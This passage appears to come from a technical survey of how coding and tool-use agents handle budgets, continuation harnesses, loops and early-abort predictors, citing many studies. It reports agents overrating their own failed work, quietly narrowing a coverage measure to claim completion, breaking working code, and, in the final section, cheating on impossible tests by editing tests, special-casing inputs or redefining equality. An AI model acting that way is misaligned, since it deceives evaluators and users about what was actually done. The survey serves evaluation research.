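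On software repairs, the share of ranges that contained the true figure went from 6.5% for Qwen3-235B to 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. Opus 4.7's ranges contained it less often than GPT-5.2's (30.3%) but were more informative, and its average score was higher (0.160 compared with 0.115). Across all four kinds of task, the highest share was 50.2%. The correlation between task success and the quality of estimates was only about 0.35, so better agents weren't reliably better estimators.

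When the models misjudged how much they would need, they usually guessed too low. This held for all 20 combinations of five models and four kinds of task. This error differs from context anxiety, in which the model underestimated the space it had left. An agent that underestimates what it needs will tend to begin work it can't finish. The models also noticed trouble late. In runs that ended in failure, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

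Training fixed some of these problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 25.5% to about 90% at predicting whether a puzzle was feasible. The ranges it predicted contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after. But models trained on one kind of task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on another.

A harness can often do better with arithmetic. If an agent has used *C* calls to finish *k* of *T* similar items, the rest should need about

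C(T − k)/k

more. For the SkillHorizon agent that stopped after 11 of 81 pages, a message with this projection would have shown that the job fitted the budget, whereas a plain counter leaves the agent to estimate its needs. The formula isn't always the better guide. In *BAGEN*'s warehouse task, the models usually beat a similar extrapolation at predicting the use of storage space, but often not at predicting costs.

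### Estimating time

Agents make the opposite error with time and overestimate how long a task will take them. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (2026) compared coding agents' predictions, in minutes, with the time they actually took. In the first experiment, the agents had to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation. Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's Claude Code, predicted an average of 99 minutes and took 85. GPT-5.5, in Codex, predicted 72 and took 17.5.

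Opus looks accurate here mostly because its runs happened to take, on average, about as long as it usually guessed. In the fitted curves, predictions rose by only about 18% for Opus and 14% for GPT-5.5 when the actual duration doubled. On a wider set of 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks, Fable 5 predicted about three times the actual duration and GPT-5.6 Sol about seven times. The error was worst on short tasks.

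Fable and Sol overestimated how long their tasks would take, and early stopping doesn't fully explain the error. Quitting early can make a forecast look too long, because an agent that predicts 60 minutes and gives up after 10 might have been right about the whole job. But among runs that scored at least 95%, Fable still predicted 3.1 times the actual duration and Sol 9.9 times.

Overestimating time could cause early stops. An agent that has an hour and expects to need 90 minutes may drop part of a job that would have taken it 18 minutes. This is only a hypothesis, because the study measured predictions and left for later work whether agents can keep to a set duration. The result doesn't contradict *BAGEN*, which had agents estimate tokens partway through a run. An agent doesn't know how fast it generates text, so it can't convert a guess about tokens into minutes.

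Agents were much better at telling how long they had already worked, provided they had evidence. Without a tool that returned the elapsed time, agents in their original session were off by only a few percentage points, because command output, file listings and logs contain many timestamps. Removing all mentions of time from a reconstructed transcript doubled the error. Giving agents the elapsed-time tool fixes this problem, as they were nearly always right when they had it.

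Showing an agent how much time it has left won't help if it thinks it has finished. On the program-rebuilding tasks, Sol in Codex tended to stop after about half an hour, almost regardless of difficulty, and averaged 82.0%. Opus 5 in Claude Code ran for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%. Sol also rated several of its runs in the mid-90s when they had scored below 50%. The harness affected how long the agent worked, since GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. In SkillHorizon, however, Sol did much better in Codex, so a harness's effect on persistence needs checking for each kind of task.

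### Reasoning effort under a tight limit

Reasoning uses up tokens and time before the agent acts, so the reasoning-effort setting affects how much of a task fits within a limit. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) compared effort settings on multiple-choice questions, using two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They let each model finish at low or medium effort, then cut off its high-effort reasoning on the same question at the same length and took the answer it favoured at that point. The lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the cut-off high-effort reasoning.

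When Carlon and colleagues stopped every run at 512 tokens, most of the advantage of low effort came from questions that the model had finished at low effort but was still working on at high effort. On questions it had finished at neither setting, the differences were small and went both ways. The advantage therefore doesn't mean that the models reasoned better at low effort, and high effort could still give more accurate answers when the model had time to finish.

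An evaluator who raises the effort level to prevent early stopping may therefore lower the score if the limit is tight. This could plausibly happen on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where limits ended most of the failed runs. The multiple-choice questions involved no tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents. Running each effort level under the real limit would measure it.

Telling a model its token limit worked poorly compared with changing the setting. Carlon and colleagues told another model, Qwen3-14B, to be concise and gave it limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens. On graduate-level science questions, its median reasoning length stayed between about 3,700 and 3,900 tokens whatever the limit, and it stayed within the 512-token limit 1.9% of the time. On a broader set of questions, simply asking for concise reasoning and an early usable answer worked better, raising accuracy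 at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%.

The researchers also tried to read the announced limit from the model's internal activity. They could do so with over 90% accuracy just before reasoning began, but their accuracy mostly fell to chance once it was under way. The limit seems to have had little influence on the reasoning that followed.

### How to state a budget

Since a bare number does so little, a budget statement should tell the agent what to do with it. It needs six parts.

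1. Name the unit and what counts towards it. The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) charges the agent for its reasoning and code but not for the task description or the environment's replies. Nabi and colleagues charged for input as well. Reading a long file is free under the first rule and expensive under the second, so the statement has to match what the harness enforces. Tool calls are easier to plan with than tokens.

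2. Give the total, based on what earlier successful runs used. The agent's own forecast is too unreliable for this.

3. Have the harness report the amount left. It can add what the previous step cost, as the *Rewards* prompt does, and a projection of what the remaining items will need.

4. Choose how often to report it. A 30-token line after each of 1,000 calls adds 30,000 tokens to the context, so a long run may do better with a line at every tenth of the budget. The last warning must come early enough for the agent to save its work and write a report.

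5. Say what happens at the limit. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives a sensible rule for Codex's goals, which are objectives that persist from turn to turn. When the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and whatever is blocking it, and name the next useful step. Reaching the limit doesn't count as completing the goal.

6. Say whether the agent should use the whole budget. For a job with clear finish conditions, it should stop when they pass. For an open-ended search for the best result, it may be right to continue until the budget is nearly gone.

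In Codex, the budget-limit message is easier to confirm than the reminders before it. Willison (2026) notes in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that the harness injects a budget-limit prompt at the end of a turn. Vaughan (2026) describes in *Rollout Token Budgets* a separate setting, off by default, that warns the agent each time it uses another 10% of its tokens. OpenAI's guide to goals doesn't mention periodic reminders. Anyone who relies on these warnings needs to turn the setting on and can check the transcript to confirm that they appear.

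For the job of moving 12 spreadsheets into a database, the statement could read:

> You may make up to 600 tool calls. Failed calls count. After each call you will see how many are left, and after each spreadsheet you will see an estimate of how many calls the remaining ones need. When 60 calls are left, start no new spreadsheet, save your work and list what is unfinished. When none are left, the harness ends the run and keeps the files as they are. Stop as soon as all five finish conditions pass, even if calls remain. Do not stop before then to save calls.

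The figures are invented, and a warning with 60 calls left comes too late if one spreadsheet takes 100. To test the budget statement, the evaluator should run the same tasks with a neutral message of similar length instead, keeping the 600-call limit in both conditions. If the agent completes no more spreadsheets with the budget statement than with the neutral message, the statement uses tokens without helping.

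## Blocking the finish, restarting the agent and resetting its context

A budget statement can tell an agent that it has 540 tool calls left, but the agent can still submit unfinished work. The harness can refuse the submission, ask for more, or replace the agent with a fresh one. Five methods are in use:

1. A work-harder loop saves each submission as a checkpoint, tells the agent to keep improving it, and lets the same agent continue with its whole history in view.
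2. A spending gate also saves each submission, but it tells the agent that the final evaluation unlocks only after it has spent a set share of the budget, such as 95%.
3. A handoff ends the agent when it submits. The harness starts a fresh agent in the same folder and gives it the saved submission, the old agent's summary and all earlier results.
4. With frequent compaction, the agent can submit whenever it likes, but the harness compacts the conversation at a low threshold, such as 40,000 tokens.
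5. A rerun loop, often called "Ralph", sends the same prompt to a new agent every time the previous one exits. The new agent gets no summary and has to work out from the files what remains to be done.

The work-harder loop and the spending gate only keep the agent from ending its run. Handoffs, compaction and rerun loops also shorten the history the agent sees. In the most direct comparison so far, shortening the history helped more than blocking the finish.

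### Learning a hidden judge's taste

Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (June 2026) describes the task behind that comparison. A language model acts as a judge and scores poems by a rubric that the agent can't see. Each rubric gives partial credit and rewards stylistic features modelled on poets such as Milton. The agent writes instructions for another model to produce the poems, chooses how many it should produce, and receives the judge's scores. Each scored poem uses up one label. The agent can try new instructions until its labels run out or it submits a final version, which Fulcrum tests on new topics.

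Some judges are stricter than others, so Fulcrum Research rescales the scores:

Ŝ = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

Here *S* is the average score with the agent's instructions, *S*₀ the average with no guidance, and *S*₁ the average when the instructions draw on the rubric. If poems average 3 with no guidance, 8 with the rubric and 5 with the agent's instructions, the result is 0.4. The result can exceed 1, because seeing the rubric doesn't guarantee the best poems.

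Fulcrum's experiments on stopping used Opus 4.6 as both agent and judge, and Haiku 4.5 to write the poems. They included five judges and budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. As the budget grew, the agents used more labels but a smaller share of the budget. They used nearly all of the two smaller budgets but left much of the 10,000-label budget unused.

### Gain per label and labels used

Fulcrum splits each result into two factors:

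total gain = average gain per label × labels used

A method that makes an agent use more resources is useful only if the extra resources improve the result. Suppose an agent gains 0.0002 per label and stops after 2,000 labels, for a total gain of 0.4. If a harness change makes it use 4,000 labels but the average gain per label falls to 0.0001, the total is still 0.4.

A model can be strong on one factor but not the other. Fable 5 beat every other model when labels were scarce, but it levelled off near Opus 4.6 at the largest budget.

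### Telling the agent that high scores are possible

Before changing the harness, Fulcrum tried adding text to the prompt. In one message, it told the agent that some instructions had a near-perfect average score, around 9 on the judge's scale, and that a score of around 4 was still far from the best. In another, it gave general advice on searching, such as trying different kinds of ideas and running controlled comparisons. Fulcrum tested the messages separately and together.

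With a budget of 1,000 labels, the learnability message alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412. It also helped Opus 4.6, and the benefit held across budgets. The agents didn't use more labels, so the improvement came from a higher gain per label. With a budget of 10,000 labels, agents given both messages used fewer labels before finishing than agents without them, used about 1.3 times as many tokens and scored higher. They apparently spent the extra tokens thinking about the results they already had.

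The message may have helped because an agent with a score of 4 can't otherwise tell whether 4 is good. It gives the agent a standard, much as a finish condition does. It's also possible that any extra text would have helped, as a neutral sentence did in the experiments by Nabi and colleagues. Fulcrum reports no neutral control, but a long appeal to "really try" that didn't mention the task had no benefit, so encouragement alone seems an unlikely explanation.

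The message also gave the agent true information it could not have known, so the gain doesn't come from effort alone. An evaluator can fairly use such a message if a reference solution shows what is achievable, as in SkillHorizon, and every model in the comparison receives the message. Without a reference solution, the message may be false, and the agent may waste its budget looking for a solution that doesn't exist, or may fake one.

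### What agents do when they can't leave

Fulcrum then added the harness methods to the combined prompt, with a budget of 10,000 labels.

| Method added to the prompt | Labels used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fewer than without the prompt | Higher score than without the prompt |
| Work-harder loop | On average under half the budget in runs that claimed exhaustion | Agents stopped experimenting, and scores stayed below those with handoff or compaction |
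| Spending gate at 95% | Nearly all | Agents wasted many labels, and scores stayed below those with handoff or compaction |
| Handoff | Far more than the baseline | Among the two best |
| Compaction every 40,000 tokens | More than with the prompt alone | Among the two best |

With the work-harder loop, agents in 13 of 15 runs eventually claimed that they had run out of ideas or had found the best solution. They kept replying to the harness but stopped buying labels. One agent called its instructions optimal after about 3,400 labels, with an average score between 5.6 and 5.9. If the learnability message was right that a score near 9 was achievable with that judge, those instructions were far from optimal.

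SkillHorizon asks the agent to confirm each final answer, which is a milder version of the same method. The request gives an agent no new reason to doubt its answer, and it didn't get the agent with 11 of 81 pages to resume work.

The spending gate produced the opposite pattern. Agents used nearly all their labels, but late in the run they had the judge rescore old instructions in very large batches just to reach the 95% mark. A larger batch measures an average more precisely, but the added precision soon stops mattering. If the scores of individual poems have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the average is about 0.11 points with 200 poems and about 0.03 with 2,000. The extra 1,800 labels are almost useless to an agent whose instructions are three points short of the best.

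A gate also makes unused allowance useless as a measure of persistence, because every run that passes the gate has used up its allowance. The evaluator has to measure what the agent did with the allowance instead, for example by counting how many new sets of instructions it tested per 1,000 labels.

### Why a shorter history may help

Handoff and the work-harder loop intercept the submission at the same point. The main difference is that handoff starts a fresh agent, while the work-harder loop sends the old one back to work. Compaction doesn't intercept anything, but it also made agents continue for longer. Handoff and compaction both leave the agent with a shorter history, so a long history may itself discourage further work, perhaps because it is full of failed attempts and the agent's own statements that it has finished. Fulcrum's results fit this explanation, but they don't isolate the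 effect of a long history because the messages the agents received also differed.

Fulcrum also tested shorter histories at 1,000 labels, where agents were already spending nearly the whole budget, so any benefit had to come from a higher gain per label. In staged handoff, the harness told the agent it had 200 labels. When the agent submitted, a fresh agent took over with another 200, for five stages in total. Staged handoff and compaction both beat the prompt alone. With a budget of 100 labels, stages of 10 labels did better than stages of 20, and both did better than a single run.

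The two methods achieved these gains with roughly 2.4 times as many tokens as the prompt alone at 1,000 labels. When Fulcrum plotted scores against tokens instead of labels, agents with the shorter history improved at about the same rate as those without it, but kept improving for longer. The extra tokens are worth using if each label takes an hour of an expert's time, but the case for them is weaker if tokens are the main expense. Fulcrum doesn't report how well the plain agent would have done with the same number of tokens used in some other way.

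Together, the prompt and handoff roughly doubled the final score at every budget, and they raised it with each of the five judges. Handoff alone also helped, though the two worked better together. A more elaborate harness, in which a manager agent divided the budget among other agents, didn't help.

The study is, as Fulcrum says, an existence proof. All the tasks belong to one artificial family, and the rubric gives partial credit, which lets an agent make steady progress that many real tasks don't allow. The agent and the judge were the same model, so the judge's preferences may have been unusually easy for the agent to learn. A set of poetry instructions also has no natural finishing point, so the task shows the benefits of continuing well but the drawbacks poorly.

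### Continuing and restarting on other tasks

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) provides independent support from computer security tasks. It gave two models, DeepSeek and MiMo, up to 2,000 turns. In a standard ReAct harness, the run ended when the agent announced that it was stopping, which happened with turns left in 96.7% of DeepSeek's runs and 92.7% of MiMo's. A second harness compacted the history and continued past such messages. With this harness, the average score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo.

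That comparison changes two things at once, but some agents also made gains after their first attempt to stop, which a harness that accepted the stop would have lost. The gains shrank as runs went on. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* follows one run in detail, in which progress resumed after compaction but later stalled, with the agent repeatedly trying to stop. One summary from that run included the judgement that the goal was impossible, so a summary can carry the old agent's pessimism into the new context. A handoff note should list what the agent tried and what happened, and leave the next agent to judge whether the task is possible.

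A fresh agent can also help when the old one keeps working on the wrong thing. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a GPT-6.1 Sol session that had spent 8.2 hours rebuilding a program called delta. When resumed for another hour, the session made 55 comparisons with the original program, 52 of them about syntax highlighting, and its score stayed at 776 of 949 hidden tests. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code passed more tests within half an hour. They compared 37 and 22 features, while the resumed session compared 6.

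This result comes from one task with one resumed session. On two other tasks, the continued session kept improving, and a fresh session's early lead was only about half a percentage point. The narrowing on delta also began before the harness compacted the conversation, so compaction didn't cause it. In a run like this, the budget figures would look normal, and only the transcript would show that the agent had settled on its own target.

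A restart needs to preserve the agent's earlier work. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group, gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts, with everything deleted between attempts, averaged 36.1. Handoff avoids this loss by passing on the files and a summary, but the new agent won't have any lesson that the old one didn't write down.

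*EdgeBench* also found that a longer history can help. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a context window of one million tokens than with one of 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Fulcrum, however, got its best results by compacting at 40,000 tokens. The two findings are compatible if shorter histories mainly help agents that would otherwise quit or stop thinking, while longer ones help agents that are already working productively. Nobody has tested both on the same tasks, so more frequent compaction isn't necessarily better.

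Anthropic found that compaction wasn't enough to eliminate context anxiety in Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent carried on with a shortened version of the same conversation. Handing off to a fresh agent worked better, but it made the harness more complicated and added tokens and delay at each handoff.

### Rerun loops

The rerun loop comes from a software engineer, Geoffrey Huntley, who named it after the hapless but eager boy in *The Simpsons*. As Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, describes it, the basic method is a single line of code that feeds the same prompt file to a coding agent forever. Most working versions add some bookkeeping. The loop in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) runs as follows:

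1. The harness resets the folder to the last saved version and starts a new session with the original instructions.
2. The agent reads the log of earlier sessions and chooses the one change that would help most.
3. It makes the change and tests it.
4. It records the result in the log and saves the new version.
5. The harness kills the session if it reaches a time limit, and anything the agent hasn't saved is lost.
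6. The harness returns to step 1.

Huntley insists on one item per session because he finds that results get worse as the context fills. A plan file tells each new agent what remains, and tests reject bad code. He reports that agents sometimes miss an existing feature when they search the code and build it again, or write placeholders that compile but do nothing. Sometimes he wakes up to a code base that no longer compiles and has to decide whether to fix it or return to an earlier version. He often throws away the plan and has an agent write a new one. The loop also repeats any mistake in its instructions. While building a programming language this way, he took a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways.

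The name "Ralph" now refers to two different algorithms. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, blocks the agent's exit and feeds the same prompt back into the session. It ends the loop when the agent outputs an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches a maximum number of rounds. Because the agent keeps its history, the plugin is closer to Fulcrum's work-harder loop than to Huntley's method. When a benchmark is said to have "used Ralph", readers should check whether each round started with an empty context.

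A loop that relies on a completion phrase can also end before the work is done. AI Hero's *Tips for AI Coding with Ralph Wiggum* describes a loop that was supposed to write tests for every command in a project. After three rounds, the agent reported that it had finished all the "user-facing" commands. It had decided that the internal ones didn't count and excluded them from the coverage measure. The remedy was to specify exactly which files the job included.

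### Tests of loops and goal modes

Some coding agents now have a goal mode, in which the harness keeps the agent working. Codex's goals are one example, and Claude Code has a version that checks a stated condition after each turn. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested loops and goal modes on 112 large programming tasks, including university projects and long sequences of changes to real software.

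The study's cleanest comparison was between ordinary runs and runs in which the harness started fresh sessions on the same files, by default up to three rounds. With Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the share of tasks completed rose from 16.96% to 25.00% (from 19 tasks to 28). With GPT-5.5 in Codex, it rose from 14.29% to 21.43%. Every combination of model and harness improved except one with an old Qwen model, which completed no tasks either way. The agents' instructions already told them not to stop at a partial fix, so restarting led to completed tasks that the instruction alone had not produced. The extra sessions also used more tokens, and even the best combination left three-quarters of the tasks unfinished.

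Results for named loop products are harder to interpret.

| Method | Model | Tasks completed | Times per run that finished work broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex goal mode | GPT-5.5 | 20.59% | 0.34 |
| Claude Code goal mode | Opus 4.6 | 17.65% | 0.13 |
| Ralph | Opus 4.7 | 7.84% | 0.17 |
| Claude Code dynamic workflows, which divide the work among several agents | Opus 4.8 | 24.11% | 0.36 |

Each row has a different model, and the last covers 112 tasks while the others cover 102. Li, Fang and colleagues say that these figures don't support a causal comparison. Still, Opus 4.7 did much worse in the Ralph loop than in Claude Code, with or without ordinary restarts. The loop or the software that connected it to the model may have caused this. Either way, putting an agent in a loop doesn't guarantee the gain that restarts gave elsewhere.

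*EdgeBench* reports a more controlled test, in which each model ran for twelve hours with and without a continuation method. The ordinary harness already blocked agents from ending the run. Goal mode raised GPT-5.4's score from 26.1 to 31.8, and a Ralph loop raised it to 27.6. GPT-5.5 gained less than a point from either method, scoring 42.6 in the ordinary harness, 43.1 in goal mode and 43.4 with a Ralph loop.

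That difference fits the view of the engineer Max Kanat-Alexander. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering*, he thinks loops may have been a temporary hack until harnesses could do the same from a single prompt. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a loop should help less in an evaluation that already blocks early exits than in one that accepts the first submission.

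An outer loop produced a larger gain on robot control. *RHO* (2026) tested coding agents on writing programs for seven simulated tasks. Single sessions with unlimited turns reached 13% to 30%, and the agents submitted too early. A loop that repeatedly revised the programs and selected among the results reached 70%, compared with 30% for a single session in Codex. Selection probably accounts for part of this gain, because picking the best of many versions can improve the result even if no agent becomes more persistent.

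Any of these methods should keep every checkpoint, since the last version isn't always the best. In design experiments with 5 to 15 rounds of feedback, an Anthropic engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run. The evaluator should use a check that the agent can see or a separate validation set to choose among checkpoints, because choosing with the final hidden test would inflate the score.

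### Choosing a method from the transcript

The right method depends on what the agent was doing before it stopped. The following table is a starting point, and some of its recommendations are based on only one or two of the studies above.

| What the transcript shows | Method to try | Sign that it has stopped helping |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits with specific requirements unmet | Reject the submission once and list those requirements | The agent submits again without using a tool |
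| The agent settles for a mediocre score and calls it good | Tell it what score is achievable, if you know | It uses more tokens, but its best score stays the same |
| The agent insists that it has tried everything | Handoff, with a record of experiments but no verdict on the task | Two fresh agents in a row fail to improve the best result |
| The agent keeps polishing one detail while other parts fail | A fresh session with the same files and the full list of requirements | The fresh session returns to the same detail |
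| The agent tests less and analyses less as the history grows | More frequent compaction | It repeats old experiments or rereads files it has just summarised |
| Each session finishes a few items of a long list | A rerun loop or goal mode with an automatic check | Finished items break, duplicates appear, or the list stops shrinking |
| The agent leaves a fixed number of required samples uncollected | A spending gate | Batches grow, or the agent submits the same inputs again |

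A spending gate makes sense only in the last row. If a survey needs 1,000 responses, the agent should collect 1,000. In most other tasks, spending is a means to a result, and a gate rewards the agent for spending even when it gets no result.

Before the run, the evaluator should decide how many rounds without improvement will end it, and how large a change counts as an improvement. Suppose the best score so far is 62, repeated measurements of the same work vary by about 2 points, and three successive handoffs give 63, 61 and 62. Those results show no clear progress, and a fourth handoff is probably a waste. If the scores had been 66, 71 and 75, it would be too early to stop.

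The evaluator should also score the first submission the harness intercepted. That score shows roughly what the agent would have achieved by itself, and comparing it with the final score shows what the extra work added. The comparison is cleanest if the agent doesn't know that the harness will send it back, because an agent that expects another round may submit a rough draft first.

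## When stopping is right, and what excessive persistence costs

Keeping an agent at work makes sense only while the extra work is likely to be worth its cost. Let *p* be the amount by which another hour of work would raise the chance of success, *V* the value of success, *C* the cost of the hour, and *R* the expected cost of any damage, which is the chance of damage times the price of repairing it. Continuing is worthwhile when

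*pV* > *C* + *R*.

Money already spent doesn't appear in the formula because stopping won't recover it.

Suppose an agent has spent $60 on a software bug, and the repair is worth $100 to the company. The agent has found the faulty function, and nine of twelve tests pass. Another hour costs $8, has about a 40% chance of finishing the repair, and can do little harm because the agent is working on a copy. The expected gain is $40 and the cost is $8, so the agent should continue, even if it had already spent $200 instead of $60.

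Suppose another agent is downloading invoices from a supplier's website, a job also worth $100, and the password has expired. Another hour of attempts costs $8 and has perhaps a 2% chance of working. It also has a 10% chance of locking the account, which would cost $150 to fix. The expected gain is $2 and the expected cost is $23 ($8 for the hour and $15 for the risk of a lockout), so the agent should stop and tell the user it needs a new password.

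When success looks unlikely, an agent can first run a cheap check of whether the task is possible. If a job pays $100, costs $20 to attempt, and has a 10% chance of being possible, attempting it loses $10 on average. If the agent can find out for $1 whether the job is possible, and attempts it only when it is, it gains $7 on average.

### Agents that continue with impossible tasks

Agents often fail to notice that a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran three strong models on tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This gave them 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that about 95% of those were impossible with the remaining tools.

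Nine models then attempted the tasks. Their instructions were to judge first whether the task was feasible, to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing, and not to substitute their own knowledge for the tool. Even so, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks on average, and the worst, the small Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%.

Runs that continued until they failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs that stopped correctly, depending on the model. For GPT-5.5, the failed runs averaged about 6,000 tokens and the correctly stopped runs about 1,300. No run lasted more than ten turns, so the waste could be much greater on a task that allows hundreds. These ratios are only approximate because the tasks a model misjudged may have needed more tokens anyway.

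In 91 of 100 cases that Cheng and colleagues inspected, the agent gave an answer without calling any of the required tools, so it wasn't persisting at all. The researchers suspect that models had memorised benchmark answers, and they list how many impossible tasks each model completed correctly. But those counts are the same as the counts of wrong continuations, so it's unclear how many of the answers were correct.

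Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced wrong continuations. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of the tasks, but on only 2.6% when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. Planning may help because the planner has to work out which tools the task needs before the executor uses them. But the researchers tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that refused everything would score perfectly. Anyone copying the design would also need to measure how often it refuses possible tasks.

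*BAGEN* tests a harness that acts on the agent's own forecasts. In replayed runs, stopping at the first forecast of "impossible" saved 28% (Opus 4.7) to 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It saved almost no tokens on the web-search tasks, where runs were short.

Whether stopping runs early is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost $2 each and 40 of them fail, so the failed runs cost $80. A stopping rule that saves half of that but loses three successes saves $40, or about $13 for each success lost. The rule is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than that, and the cost of asking the model after every turn lowers the threshold.

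### Predicting failure from outside the agent

An early abort means deliberately stopping a run that is predicted to fail, in order to save budget. The agent can make this prediction, or researchers can train a separate predictor on completed runs with known outcomes.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. After each of the first six rounds, a simple classifier scores the risk of failure from the hidden state at the end of the agent's action, and the harness ends the run if the score is above a threshold. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the classifier separated failing runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round.

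A run that would succeed must pass all six checks to finish, so each check can add to the number of successful runs stopped by mistake. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs together pass 98% if they reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for the whole run, such as keeping 90% of successes. They search for the thresholds that save the most tokens while meeting the target, with a small margin, on separate tasks. If no thresholds qualify, the harness doesn't end any runs early.

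Across three small models and two environments, TextCraft and a simulated shop, the method saved 24.7% to 60.2% of generated tokens with a target of 90%, and 13.6% to 45.0% with a target of 95%. Verifying a target takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the checks keep at least 99% of successes, an evaluator needs about 299 new successful runs, all of which must survive. If the checks kept only 99% of successes, the chance of all 299 surviving would be about 5% (0.99²⁹⁹).

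Closed-model providers usually don't expose hidden states. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need them because it uses only text already available to the harness. Its predictor is a group of small language models trained on software repairs and their final test results. It reads the agent's three most recent steps and the step count, first at step 5 and then at every third step. The researchers chose a threshold that would stop at most 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set, then applied it to recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, where runs were more expensive.

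| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The 5% limit did not hold for Luna's runs on Pro, where the predictor stopped 40 of 144 successful runs (28%). Luna's successful runs were longer on Pro than on Verified (a median of 16 steps compared with 13), so the predictor checked them more times. It may also have given them higher risk scores. Evaluators should calibrate a threshold on successful runs from the tasks where they will use it.

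Liang and colleagues also derive when early aborts reduce the cost per success. Let *g* be the fraction of running costs that the aborts avoid, *m* the cost of monitoring as a fraction of running costs, and *r* the fraction of successes lost. The new cost per success, divided by the old, is

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*),

so the rule saves money only if *g* > *m* + *r*. For Luna on Pro, the published figures imply that total spending fell by about 45% while successes fell by 28%.

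Monitoring can cost more than it saves. Luna's 425 runs on Verified cost $28.44 in total. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge them while they were running would have cost $33.20, compared with $0.44 for StopLoss. Opus 5 was the most accurate judge of Sonnet's runs on Verified and avoided 16.0% of their cost, but its fees came to 44.9% of that cost.

Signals that take less compute can also work. *AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) aims to save energy on laptops. Its predictor uses the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, the length of its output, and how much each step repeats the one before. It reduced the energy wasted on failed runs by 15–20% while losing less than 5% of successes.

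### Why a best-performance evaluation should let runs finish

An evaluator who wants to know the best an agent can do is already willing to pay for the full budget. Stopping a run early can't raise the score, and it lowers the score if the run would have succeeded. On SWE-bench Pro, Luna solved 144 of 213 tasks (67.6%) when every run finished. With StopLoss ending runs early, it would have scored 48.8%, but each success would have cost 24% less.

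Early aborts can also distort comparisons between models. Sonnet 4.6 solved 50.2% of the same tasks when every run finished and would have solved 46.0% with StopLoss. Luna's lead over Sonnet 4.6 would have shrunk from 17.4 points to 2.8, because the predictor would have stopped many more of Luna's successful runs.

Another problem is that the predictor learns from runs in one harness. A run that would fail in that harness might succeed after a reminder or a handoff to a fresh agent, so an evaluator testing those methods needs to let the run continue. The evaluator can still record the predictor's warnings without stopping runs, and use them to choose which transcripts to read.

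Stopping an agent early can improve results if the saved steps are put to better use. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) had a stronger agent take over after the first one stopped early, and got better performance from the same total number of steps. That is a sensible way to run a service, but the score is for both agents together, so it doesn't measure what the first could do alone.

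### Needless changes, cheating and exceeding the task

An agent that has to keep working after it has finished will often change something, such as code that already works, and may break it. In the LoopsBench tests, agents in loops and goal modes sometimes broke working code this way. Other agents just keep spending, like those behind Fulcrum's spending gate. Lu and colleagues found that agents in simulated physical environments often got stuck in repetitive loops. Telling them they could exit, or having the harness check for completion, removed many redundant steps with only a small loss of performance.

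Cheating is a more serious risk, because it can make a score look better. An agent that keeps trying after it runs out of honest ways to finish a task may look for loopholes, and *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes persistence as a central precursor of this behaviour. The clearest test of whether persistence instructions cause cheating would be to give agents impossible tasks with and without an order to keep working. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, but several published experiments are similar.

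*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counts as cheating. Some agents edited the tests, although they were told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, or redefined equality so that any answer would pass.

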